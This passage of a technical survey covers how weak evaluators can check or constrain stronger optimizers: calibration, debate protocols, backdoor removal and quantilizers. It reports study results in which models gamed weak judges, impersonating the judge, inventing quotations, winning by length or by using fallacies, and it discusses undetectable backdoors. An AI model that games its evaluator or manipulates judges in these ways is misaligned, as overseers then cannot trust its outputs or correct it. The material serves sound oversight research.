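Groups outside the class can be large. Suppose a pseudorandom generator with a secret seed produces one bit for each case, and the evaluator predicts 1/2 every time. No efficient test can distinguish the real bits from coin tosses, so the evaluator passes every efficient test. Someone who knows the seed still wins 0.50 on every contract, as in the factoring bet. The evaluator's error is 0.5 on the cases whose bit is 1, which make up half of the total. The αN bound doesn't apply because no efficient test can identify those cases. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that the learner may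 end up with an incorrect model whose errors efficient inspection cannot detect.

### Forecasting against an adversary

Some guarantees hold without a fixed distribution. In the sequential setting, a forecaster announces a probability each day, an adversary chooses the outcome, and the forecaster sees that outcome before the next day.

The adversary can defeat any forecaster who doesn't randomize by working out each forecast in advance, making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, and keeping it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points. But Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated, with high probability, on every possible sequence.

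One simple method allows only certain forecasts, such as 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%. For each forecast, the forecaster keeps a tally of how many more rainy days there have been than it predicted, counting only the days it was used. The tally for 0% can't be negative and the tally for 100% can't be positive, so there must be two neighbouring forecasts where the lower one's tally is zero or more and the upper one's is zero or less. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, favouring the one with the smaller error so far. Whether or not it rains, the expected effects on the two tallies then nearly offset each other. The long-run error shrinks as the allowed forecasts get closer together.

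The adversary may have unlimited computation, because no amount of computation can predict the forecaster's next coin toss. Noarov and Roth use an online algorithm that achieves multicalibration against any adversary of this kind. This guarantee may not protect an evaluator against a stronger optimizer, because it covers only the average over many rounds and the optimizer may need to succeed only once. If the average error over a million rounds is 0.01, the forecaster could be completely wrong in 10,000 of them. The forecaster must also learn the true outcome after each round, which is impossible if a bad choice does its harm years later.

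A calibrated forecaster can also lose every bet, as in the factoring bet. But if the forecaster can see which side the optimizer wants before quoting a price, then "the optimizer wants remainder 1" is a subgroup it can be multicalibrated on. A forecaster that is multicalibrated on this subgroup will learn to quote a price near 1 in those rounds, though only after losing some bets and only if the optimizer keeps playing.

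Predictors don't need randomness when the cases come independently from one distribution. Until 2026, the methods that needed the fewest examples all produced randomized predictors, which can give two identical people different scores. For a total calibration error of ε in every subgroup, these methods needed on the order of 1/ε³ examples, while the best deterministic method needed about 1/ε⁶. For ε = 0.1, that is a thousand examples versus a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Noarov and Roth then found a deterministic method that also needs only about 1/ε³.

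Tossing a randomized predictor's coins once and keeping the results does not work in general. In one example, half of all cases are of one type and always have outcome 0, while the rest are of another type and always have outcome 1. A randomized predictor gives the first type a score of 1/3 two thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and gives the second type 2/3 two thirds of the time and 1/3 otherwise. It is perfectly calibrated, because a third of the cases that receive 1/3 have outcome 1, as do two thirds of those that receive 2/3. But any predictor that assigns each type a fixed score of 1/3 or 2/3 has a calibration error of at least 1/6.

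Noarov and Roth solve this by first estimating a range for the true probability of each type of case. The range is narrow for types that appear often in the data and wide for rare ones, and the randomized predictor must stay close to it. Fixing the coin tosses then changes little, because the common types have little randomness left and the errors on the rare types tend to cancel. The resulting predictor is easier to audit and reproduce, but it has no protection against an adversary who reads it and then chooses the cases, since the result assumes that cases are drawn independently.

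### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues use traders instead of tests. A reasoner sets prices each day for mathematical statements, and a slow theorem prover gradually settles which statements are true. Traders see the prices and buy or sell. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a short account of the theory, states the central requirement: no efficiently computable trader may exploit the prices. A reasoner that meets it is a logical inductor, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can be one. On day n, their algorithm works as follows:

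1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all efficient traders, gives each a limited budget, and combines them into one large trader in which those further down the list count for less.
2. It looks for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ, however the open statements turn out. Such prices exist because each trader must respond continuously to prices. If the large trader wants to buy a share the price goes up, if it wants to sell the price goes down, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices is stable under this adjustment.
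3. It finds the prices by trying every possible set until one works.

The large trader's total gain therefore never reaches 1. If any trader on the list could exploit the prices, the large trader could too, so no trader on the list can. A logical inductor also learns sensible averages. If efficient traders, even those who watch the prices, cannot predict the distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 0.10.

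Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "abysmal". They give no figure because the running time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the prices. It is also impossible to compute how fast a logical inductor learns. If we could calculate how long a theorem's price takes to pass any given level below 1, we could decide whether a statement is provable by waiting that long and checking its price. No algorithm can decide this for every statement.

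The guarantee also allows very large gains as long as they are finite. The proof implies that a trader in position k on the list, with a budget of b, can gain at most about 3 × 2^(k+b). For the hundredth trader, with a budget of 1, the limit is about 8 × 10³⁰.

The algorithm runs every trader it protects against, so in the long run it computes more than any one of them. It is a strong evaluator facing weaker optimizers, the reverse of the case in the central question. If factoring is hard, a trader that can factor large numbers quickly is not on the list, and the guarantee does not cover it. The construction would also work with a different list, but the algorithm would still have to run every trader on it.

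### Fast tests that only a powerful forecaster can pass

In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved a theorem about tests that reach a verdict after a finite number of rounds and rarely fail a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. For any such test, some randomized forecaster who knows nothing about the process can pass just as reliably, whatever happens. Pomatto (2021) points out that someone hiring a forecaster therefore can't use many tests to distinguish a true expert from a strategic forecaster who only wants to look like one. A test can avoid this result only if it doesn't meet one of the theorem's conditions. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) constructs such a test, which every uninformed forecaster fails on some sequences.

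Sandroni's proof does not limit how much the uninformed forecaster computes. The lack of a limit hardly matters for calibration tests. *Expressible inspections* (2013) notes that researchers have found a polynomial-time strategy for passing each of these tests, but that it is unclear whether such strategies exist for a broader class of tests.

Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, constructed a fast test that no efficient uninformed forecaster can always pass if factoring is hard. The forecaster predicts a sequence of bits one at a time. The test reads the first part of the sequence as a number m and the rest as a possible list of its prime factors. The forecaster passes if the list is wrong. If the list is right, the forecaster fails when the probability it gave to the list's bits after seeing m is below a threshold ε.

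A forecaster who knows the true probabilities fails with probability less than ε, because it fails only if the correct factors appear when their true probability was below ε. An uninformed forecaster must be able to pass even if the sequence always lists the correct factors, so it must give them a probability of at least ε for every m. Anyone could then factor m by drawing random bits according to its forecasts and checking the result, which would take about 20 attempts on average with ε = 0.05. The argument also works when the data are just the product of two large random primes followed by the primes themselves, so the test does not depend on unusual data.

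An evaluator that efficient traders cannot exploit can still fail this test. A trader has to bet before the factors appear, while the test only checks the forecasts afterwards, by multiplying the factors and checking that they are prime. The test therefore needs far less computation than a forecaster that always passes it.

Fortnow and Vohra also proved a more general result that needs no hardness assumption. Given any limit on a forecaster's running time, they construct a test that takes only polynomially longer and that every forecaster within the limit eventually fails. For a single forecaster that doesn't randomize, the construction runs the forecaster and always picks a next bit that the forecaster gives a probability of at most 1/2. After 20 steps, the forecaster has given the whole sequence a probability of less than one in a million. If that sequence occurs, anyone who gave it too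 low a probability fails the test. An expert who knows the true probabilities will almost never fail, because a sequence with a tiny true probability almost never occurs. An opponent who can run the evaluator and has some extra time can therefore find a sequence that the evaluator predicts badly.

Their strongest test replaces the factors with the record of an interactive proof, in which a prover with unlimited computation convinces an efficient verifier that a statement is true by answering a series of random questions. The sequence of bits lists the questions and answers. An uninformed forecaster that always passes must give the correct answers a reasonable probability, so anyone could use its forecasts to play the prover. The forecaster must therefore be able to solve every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The test stays fast because the prover's answers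 are easy to check.

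## The view that a weak evaluator can check a stronger system's argument

Checking a list of prime factors is much easier than finding it, which is how Fortnow and Vohra's fast test could defeat far more powerful forecasters. An evaluator can use the same gap to protect itself by accepting an option only if the optimizer supplies an easily checked argument for it, instead of trying to anticipate what the optimizer will find. In the factoring bet, the optimizer would have to supply the factors along with its claim. Ball and colleagues proved that for some models no fast filter can screen out every harmful input. Their theorem does not rule out this approach, because the filters it covers get no help from the stronger system.

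### Checking a product without computing it

Suppose an optimizer multiplies two square tables of numbers, A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and claims that the product is C. Repeating the work by the school method takes n³ multiplications. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quicker check:

1. Toss a coin for each of n positions to get a random list r of zeros and ones.
2. Compute Br, then A(Br), then Cr.
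3. Accept C if A(Br) equals Cr.

This takes about 3n² multiplications, which for n = 10,000 is 300 million instead of a trillion.

A correct C always passes. If C is wrong, the table D = AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is the sum of the entries in row i of D at the positions where r is 1. With every other coin toss fixed, changing the toss for position j changes this sum by the nonzero entry, so at most one of the toss's two results can make the sum zero. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/2, and it passes 20 independent trials with probability at most 1/2²⁰, just under one in a million.

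The guarantee holds however fast the optimizer is, as long as the optimizer announces C before the evaluator tosses the coins that determine r. An optimizer that knew r in advance could add to AB any nonzero table D for which Dr is zero, and the wrong product would always pass.

### Questioning a prover

Many true claims have no known short written proof. An efficient verifier can check some of these by questioning an untrusted prover, as in the interactive proofs that Fortnow and Vohra used for their strongest test. Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved the theorem IP = PSPACE, which means that a verifier can use this method to confirm the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponential time. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length.

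The central technique checks enormous sums. Suppose the prover claims that a polynomial f in 100 variables, with degree at most 3 in each, adds up to S over all 2¹⁰⁰ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. The verifier asks for the polynomial g in the first variable that remains after summing over the other 99, and checks that g(0) + g(1) = S. If S is wrong, any g that passes this check is wrong too. Two different polynomials of degree at most 3 agree at no more than 3 points, so if the verifier picks a value for the first variable at random from a trillion possibilities, the false g will almost certainly give the wrong value there. The prover must then justify g's value at that point in the same way, one variable per round. After 100 rounds, the verifier computes f itself at the chosen values to check the prover's last claim. The verifier accepts a false sum with probability at most 300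 in a trillion. The full protocol for PSPACE adds steps that keep the degrees low.

Without randomness, the prover could work out every question in advance and send all its answers at once, so the conversation would be no better than an ordinary written proof.

The last round needs a formula for f because the verifier has to evaluate f at values other than 0 and 1. Human judgment has no such formula. One can ask a person whether a contract clause is fair, but not how they would judge a point partway between two clauses. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) therefore treat human judgment as a black box, which one can query without seeing how it works. They point out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that query black boxes.

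### Adding a second prover

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a different arrangement called debate. Two equally capable AI systems, Alice and Bob, defend opposite answers, and a human judge picks the winner. To test the claim that White can force a win in a game, Alice plays White, Bob plays Black, and the judge looks only at the final position. For a long computation, Alice states what the memory contains at the halfway point, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong. After 40 such rounds, a dispute about a trillion steps narrows to one.

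Debate also works for every problem in PSPACE. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) notes that this result still holds with black boxes, because the judge can query the box about the last step. The judge also reads very little. In one protocol from *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes down the value of every gate in a logic circuit and Bob points to one that is wrong. With a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to locate the gate and 3 more to check it.

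These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computation, because Bob has to know which half is wrong, and finding out could take him exponentially long. In doubly-efficient debate, the subject of the 2023 paper, the honest debater needs only time of order T log T for a computation of T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited time. Alice writes out the whole argument, Bob points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that place. If human judgments are consistent, the number of them the judge needs does not grow with T. This works only if Alice can write an argument that a person could in principle check line by line.

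Real people disagree, so a second version has Alice predict what fraction of raters would accept each step. The judge then needs on the order of K² judgments, where K limits how much a small shift in the raters' answers can change the final result. With the constants in the published protocol, this is about 20 million judgments even when K is 1. The paper's motivating example is a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. If any one of 1,000 clauses could spoil the contract, K could be around 1,000, and the judge would need a million times as many judgments as when K is 1.

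### Flaws that neither debater can find

A dishonest Alice can exploit Bob's limited computation if she doesn't write out the whole argument. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it arose in experiments.

Suppose N is a 600-digit product of two large primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible smaller factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of N. Bob picks an interval, she divides it into ten more, and so on. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows N is not prime, so they know one of her claims is false. But finding the false one means factoring N. If Bob guesses, his chance of reaching the factor after 300 rounds is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰, so the judge will almost certainly see Alice win even though both debaters know she is wrong.

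Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, responded by letting Bob be uncertain. Bob starts by giving a probability that the main claim is true. Each round then has three steps:

1. Alice bets that Bob's probability for the current claim is too high or too low, and divides the claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. Alice gains if these imply a figure on the side she bet on, and loses if they imply one on the other side.
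3. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round. In the last round, human judgment takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

In the example, Bob can say that each interval has a 90% chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know which interval contains a factor, so she can't profit by betting against him. She also loses her opening reward, which depends on Bob's initial probability that N is prime.

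The protocol requires Alice's argument to be stable. It is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Let d be the number of times the claim is divided. An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument earns an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on almost every question. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average payoff to

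$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is right}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta,$$

where η is a small error that Bob can reduce by computing more. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. An earlier preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error.

The proof gives Bob probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, much like the outcome indistinguishability of Dwork and colleagues. It has two drawbacks for an evaluator facing a stronger optimizer. Bob's strategy can call on Alice's own strategy at every step, so he needs at least her computing power, and only the judge can be weak. His computation also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its method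 for constructing him would require already knowing the true answers, so in practice he would have to come from training.

### Spot checks and delicate arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Alice answers each subclaim. Bob either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or picks a random subclaim to pursue.

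Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the studies as supportive. A random study from her two thirds then has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of being misreported, so ρ is 4. If she says that 50 out of 99 studies support the claim, it could be false with only one study misreported, so ρ is 50.

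Over d rounds, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, this minimum is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 repetitions would catch the claim 99% of the time. Checking everything would mean looking at 99⁵ (about 9.5 billion) items. Li and colleagues also proved that no method that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better. If every step has a sensitivity of at least 4, a checker that is right 90% of the time needs at least 820 judgments.

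In this protocol, Bob only has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on the subclaims. He doesn't need to find the flaw or match her abilities. For a rule as simple as a majority vote, a weak evaluator could take Bob's role itself.

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful, so they use a single prover instead. If the result of a computation stays the same when a fraction ε of the human judgments are wrong, the prover can convince a verifier that makes on the order of 1/ε judgments. This version protects only against provers with limited computation. Like the protocol of Li and colleagues, it does not help with delicate arguments.

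### Experiments with weaker judges

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The paper compared this setup with "consultancy", in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic. The table gives each model's success rate when solving the tasks alone and the change in the judge's score, which weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally.

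| Task | Debater | Judge | Change with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 points |

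The small changes in the second and third rows could be chance. In the other three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal produced no measurable improvement. Five pairs are too few to establish the pattern, but it fits the theory, in which an argument helps an evaluator only if the evaluator checks it.

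Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker judge that did not have the answers. Without a critic, the model learned to please the judge, an example of reward over-optimization. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained commentary impersonating the judge or a critic. With a critic trained alongside it, the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and accuracy held up as training continued. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

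The critic also exploited the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the solutions it was criticizing.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) collected 507 human judgments on little-known scientific and technical topics. People chose between two statements before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing would give 50%. It did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one side. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall may be due to chance.

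Debaters can also sway people without better evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 people debates about detective stories with known culprits. When one side used jargon, fallacies, extra length or a repeated early framing, verdicts moved towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. Liu and colleagues had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect of those not tested on people may be lower. An optimizer could also select its arguments by testing them on AI judges.

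### Claims that do not break into steps

The debate protocols with formal guarantees treat human judgment of the last step as correct. They can show what people would conclude after careful reflection, but if people are wrong about the steps, the debate will give the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to value judgments, where a judge may find it harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasion.

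Dividing a claim into subclaims also requires a rule, agreed in advance, for combining the answers to the parts into an answer to the whole. A majority vote may work for a question about published studies. It is much less clear what rule would determine whether a plan is good for the people it affects, since its effects may matter only in combination.

Even when a rule exists, it may be too sensitive. "Nothing in this plan will cause serious harm" is false if any part of the plan is harmful, so ρ equals the number of parts, and random checks save nothing over checking every part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could use machine-checked proofs for delicate mathematical claims and prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. But neither method is enough for a claim that is both delicate and a matter of judgment, as the claim that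 a plan is harmless can be.

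## The view that bad inputs can be made harmless without being found

An evaluator that can't check an argument for an option may still be able to keep a bad option from doing damage. The paper that introduced undetectable backdoors called for defences of this kind. Or Zamir, who co-wrote it, later compared them to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that such a defence exists for some kinds of model.

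### Correcting a program with its own answers

The idea comes from work on self-correcting programs in the 1980s. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, which means that it keeps only the remainder after division by n. It gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To find x + y without relying on P's direct answer, pick a random number u and compute

$$P\bigl(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\bigr).$$

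The two uses of u cancel, so the result is x + y modulo n whenever all three calls are right. With n = 100, x = 47, y = 85 and u = 60, the inner calls give 7 and 25, and the outer call gives 32, the remainder when 132 is divided by 100.

Each call has a 15% chance of being wrong, so a run of three calls errs at most 45% of the time. Because this is less than half, repeating the run with a fresh u each time and taking the majority answer reduces the error. A majority of 101 runs errs at most about 16% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 runs less than 0.1%. The user doesn't need to know which inputs P gets wrong. If P were wrong on more than a sixth of inputs, the bound for a single run would exceed one half, and the majority vote would no longer be guaranteed to reduce the error.

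An optimizer with unlimited time could find a pair x and y that P adds incorrectly, but it can't predict u, so the repeated runs would still almost certainly give the right answer, provided the errors are scattered. An attacker who could choose where P makes errors might make it wrong on every sum whose first term is 47. These are only 1% of all sums when n is 100, but the first inner call for 47 + 85 would always be wrong. A defence against backdoors therefore needs every query to look like a random input, whatever input the attacker has chosen.

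### Removing a backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues consider a defender whose model is accurate on average, but an attacker may have chosen it from all the equally accurate models. The defender can check the average accuracy on labelled examples. A secure defence turns the model into a clean one, or gives a clean answer for one input, and the result must be essentially the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. The defence must also take less computation than training a new model, because otherwise the defender could discard the suspect model and train another.

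They proved that this is possible for three classes of true function, always assuming that inputs are spread uniformly over their range. In the first class, an input is a list of n values, each +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of the values. The majority of three votes, for example, is

$$\tfrac12\,(x_1+x_2+x_3)-\tfrac12\,x_1x_2x_3.$$

A function is "Fourier-heavy" if every weight that isn't zero has a size of at least some τ, which is 1/2 here. The defence has three steps:

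1. Query the suspect model to find every product that has a large weight in it, using an efficient algorithm by Goldreich and Levin.
2. Estimate the weights of these products from fresh labelled examples, ignoring the weights in the model.
3. Add up the weighted products to get a clean function.

The suspect model may be wrong on at most a (τ/12)² fraction of inputs, which is about 0.17% for the majority of three. At that accuracy, none of its weights can be off by more than τ/3, or 1/6. The four true products therefore have weights of at least 1/3, and all other products have at most 1/6. The attacker can't hide a true product or slip in a false one, and the fresh examples determine everything else.

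This class includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the n values. If no product involves more than log₂ n values, the defence runs in polynomial time, whereas nobody knows how to learn such functions that quickly from random examples. But the suspect model has to be extremely accurate. With n = 1,000, weights may be as small as 0.002, so the guarantee holds only if the model makes no more than about 3 errors per 100 million inputs.

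The second class consists of linear functions of n real numbers, for which the defence cleans one answer at a time. To find the value at an input x\*, it draws two points on a straight line through x\*, each uniformly random on its own. Because the true function is linear, its values at these points determine its value at x\*. The defence repeats this several times and takes the median, so a minority of corrupted points has little effect. It needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n, whereas learning a linear function takes on the order of n examples.

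This method's weakness is that it magnifies small errors. In high dimensions, two random points are usually far from x\* and nearly the same distance from it. Suppose the distances are 0.9 and 1, and the model's values are accurate to within 0.01. Extending the line back to x\* can then give an answer that is off by 0.19. In general, an answer within δ of the truth requires a model accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, or δ/2,000 when n is 100. Goldwasser and colleagues reduced this magnification somewhat for cases where the noise in the true labels is harmless.

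The third class is polynomials of degree d. The defence uses d + 1 points on the line instead of two, and errors can grow by a factor on the order of (nd²)ᵈ. For n = 100 and d = 2, that is about 160,000, ignoring constants.

### Why the true function needs structure

All these defences work out the answer for one input from the answers for others. If the true function is an arbitrary table of zeros and ones, the other entries give no information about the missing one. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, in this case, querying the suspect model is no more useful than drawing a similar number of labelled examples. A theorem by Vitaly Feldman implies that, without an assumption about how inputs are distributed, access to a model cannot make learning substantially faster than learning from random examples.

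Randomized smoothing is a simpler defence that doesn't need equations of this kind. It queries the classifier on several slightly altered copies of an input x\* and takes the majority answer. This has worked well in practice against adversarial inputs, but it fails against a dishonest trainer, who can corrupt the classifier's answers on every input close to x\* with almost no effect on average accuracy. The classifier then gives the attacker's answer on all the altered copies. Self-correction avoids this because it spreads its queries over the whole range of inputs.

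Self-correction gives an evaluator a guarantee that covers every input, however long a stronger optimizer took to find it. But the evaluator must already be right about most random inputs, and the true values must follow a known kind of rule, as they do for addition and linear functions. No obvious rule gives the value of a business plan as a combination of the values of randomly chosen plans. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could one day protect real models.

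### Answering correctly without raising an alarm

If a defender can give the right answer to a bad input, can it also recognise the input as bad? Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, found that this depends on whether a question has one right answer or many. They assume an honest trainer, who also runs the defence, and define a game in three rounds:

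1. The trainer learns a model from examples and sends it to the attacker.
2. The attacker studies the model and sends back an input.
3. The defender responds to the input.

In defence by detection, the defender only decides whether to raise an alarm, and it loses if the model is wrong about the input and it raises no alarm. In defence by mitigation, the defender also gives its own answer, and it loses only if that answer is wrong and it raises no alarm. In both cases, the defender may only rarely raise an alarm about ordinary inputs.

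For classification, where each input has one correct label, a task allows detection exactly when it allows mitigation. A defender that can detect bad inputs can mitigate by passing on the model's answer and raising an alarm when it detects one. A defender that can mitigate can detect bad inputs by comparing its own answer with the model's and raising an alarm if they differ. They must differ whenever the model is wrong and the defender is right. If each gets 1% of ordinary inputs wrong, they differ on at most 2%, so false alarms are rare.

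The comparison fails for generative tasks, such as writing a summary, because two good answers usually differ. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not. Its inputs come in levels of difficulty, and a correct answer to an input at level k is another input at level k + √k or above. Each input carries a short proof that its maker has enough digital signatures for that level. The signatures come from the training examples, so a model needs about K examples to handle inputs up to level K.

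The attacker starts with an easy input, feeds the model's answer back to it as the next input, and continues until the model fails. If K is a million, this takes about 2,000 steps and produces an input just above the model's highest level. The attacker then encrypts this input. Half of all ordinary inputs are encrypted too, so the defender can't tell that this one is unusually hard.

But the defender can still answer the attacker's input. The encryption is fully homomorphic, so anyone can compute with the encrypted data without decrypting it. The defender uses on the order of √K extra examples, or about a thousand if K is a million, to build a slightly stronger model that handles the input. Detection remains impossible even if the defender uses far more examples than the trainer did and the attacker uses only a handful.

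The stronger model has to stay hidden, because otherwise the attacker could surpass it in the same way. The defender may collect the extra examples during training, as long as the model it releases doesn't use them. All parties run in polynomial time, and the proof assumes that three advanced cryptographic tools exist, including a special form of homomorphic encryption.

The result shows that an evaluator can sometimes withstand an attack without recognising it. The defender's advantage is in data, since the guarantee for mitigation covers only attackers that draw far fewer than K examples. It does not cover the central case, in which the optimizer has all of the evaluator's data and more computing power.

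### Limiting the search

Another approach is to weaken the search instead of repairing the evaluator's answers. In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to systems that always take the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the best fraction q.

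Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Restricting the choice to a fraction q can make an action at most 1/q times as likely, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. For any measure of harm c(a) that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c(a)] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c(a)].$$

If q is 0.01 and the expected harm under the trusted distribution is 0.001, the expected harm under the quantilizer is at most 0.1. In the worst case, one trusted action in a thousand is disastrous and the evaluator gives all of these actions top scores, so they make up a tenth of the top-scoring 1% that the quantilizer samples from. A system that always took the highest-scoring action would then choose a disastrous one every time.

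The bound holds however wrong the scores are, even if nobody knows what the harm is or which actions cause it. It has the same form as the αN limit for small subgroups. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit expected harm in this way.

Only someone who controls the search can use this protection. A company can build a quantilizer to choose its own system's actions, but a spammer has no reason to send a random message from the best 1%.

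Repeated decisions also weaken the bound. If a system picks from the best tenth of actions at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution, even though each step looks fairly ordinary. A quantilizer might also build a second system that maximizes without limit, though MIRI argues that it probably won't if building such a system is very unusual under the trusted distribution.

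### When quantilizing beats imitation

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compares quantilizing with maximizing the score and with imitating the trusted distribution. It splits true performance into the score and a part the designer left out. Suppose the omitted part is never positive and lowers performance by at most k on average in human demonstrations. Then a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of actions, ranked by score, has an expected performance of at least its expected score minus k/q. With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the guarantee subtracts 10 points from the quantilizer's expected score and 1 from the imitator's. The quantilizer therefore has the better guarantee only if the top tenth of actions score, on average, more than 9 points above the average for all actions.

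The guarantee disappears if the hidden part can also be positive without limit. Suppose half of the demonstrated actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. The hidden part averages zero, but the highest-scoring actions may all come from the harmful half, so only imitation has a guarantee in this case.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with a misleading score. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although the real aim was to keep moving forward. Systems trained to maximize the score got high scores but performed badly on all three tasks; the hopping robot leaned over and fell. Quantilizers did better than these systems on every task. On the hopping task, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat imitation, while those with larger q gained little. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than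 imitation. One of these was a pinball game, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. The quantilizers learned from a limited number of recorded games, so they only approximated the ideal version.

### How much search the evidence allows

The essay *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes a way to choose q. Soft optimization refers to methods that deliberately stop short of the highest score. The designer measures how far the evaluator's scores are from the true values on ordinary options, using held-out data. If the average error is at most e under the trusted distribution, it is at most e/q under the quantilizer, so a more accurate evaluator allows a smaller q and a harder search. A designer who can tolerate an average error of 0.2 could use q = 0.1 if e is 0.02, and q = 0.01 if e is 0.002.

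The essay's full method chooses the distribution over plans that has the highest worst-case value across all the possibilities the error limit allows. In the essay's simulated examples, this distribution was often exactly a quantilizer. Sometimes it also excluded the very highest-scoring plans because their estimated values were too uncertain.

The AI Safety Camp team considered soft optimization as a way to cope with approximate beliefs. Its *AISC team report* points out that stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size, a standard way of training neural networks, is already a soft optimizer, because it keeps moving around near the best weights instead of settling on them. The team did not derive a limit on harm from this.

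### The price of searching less

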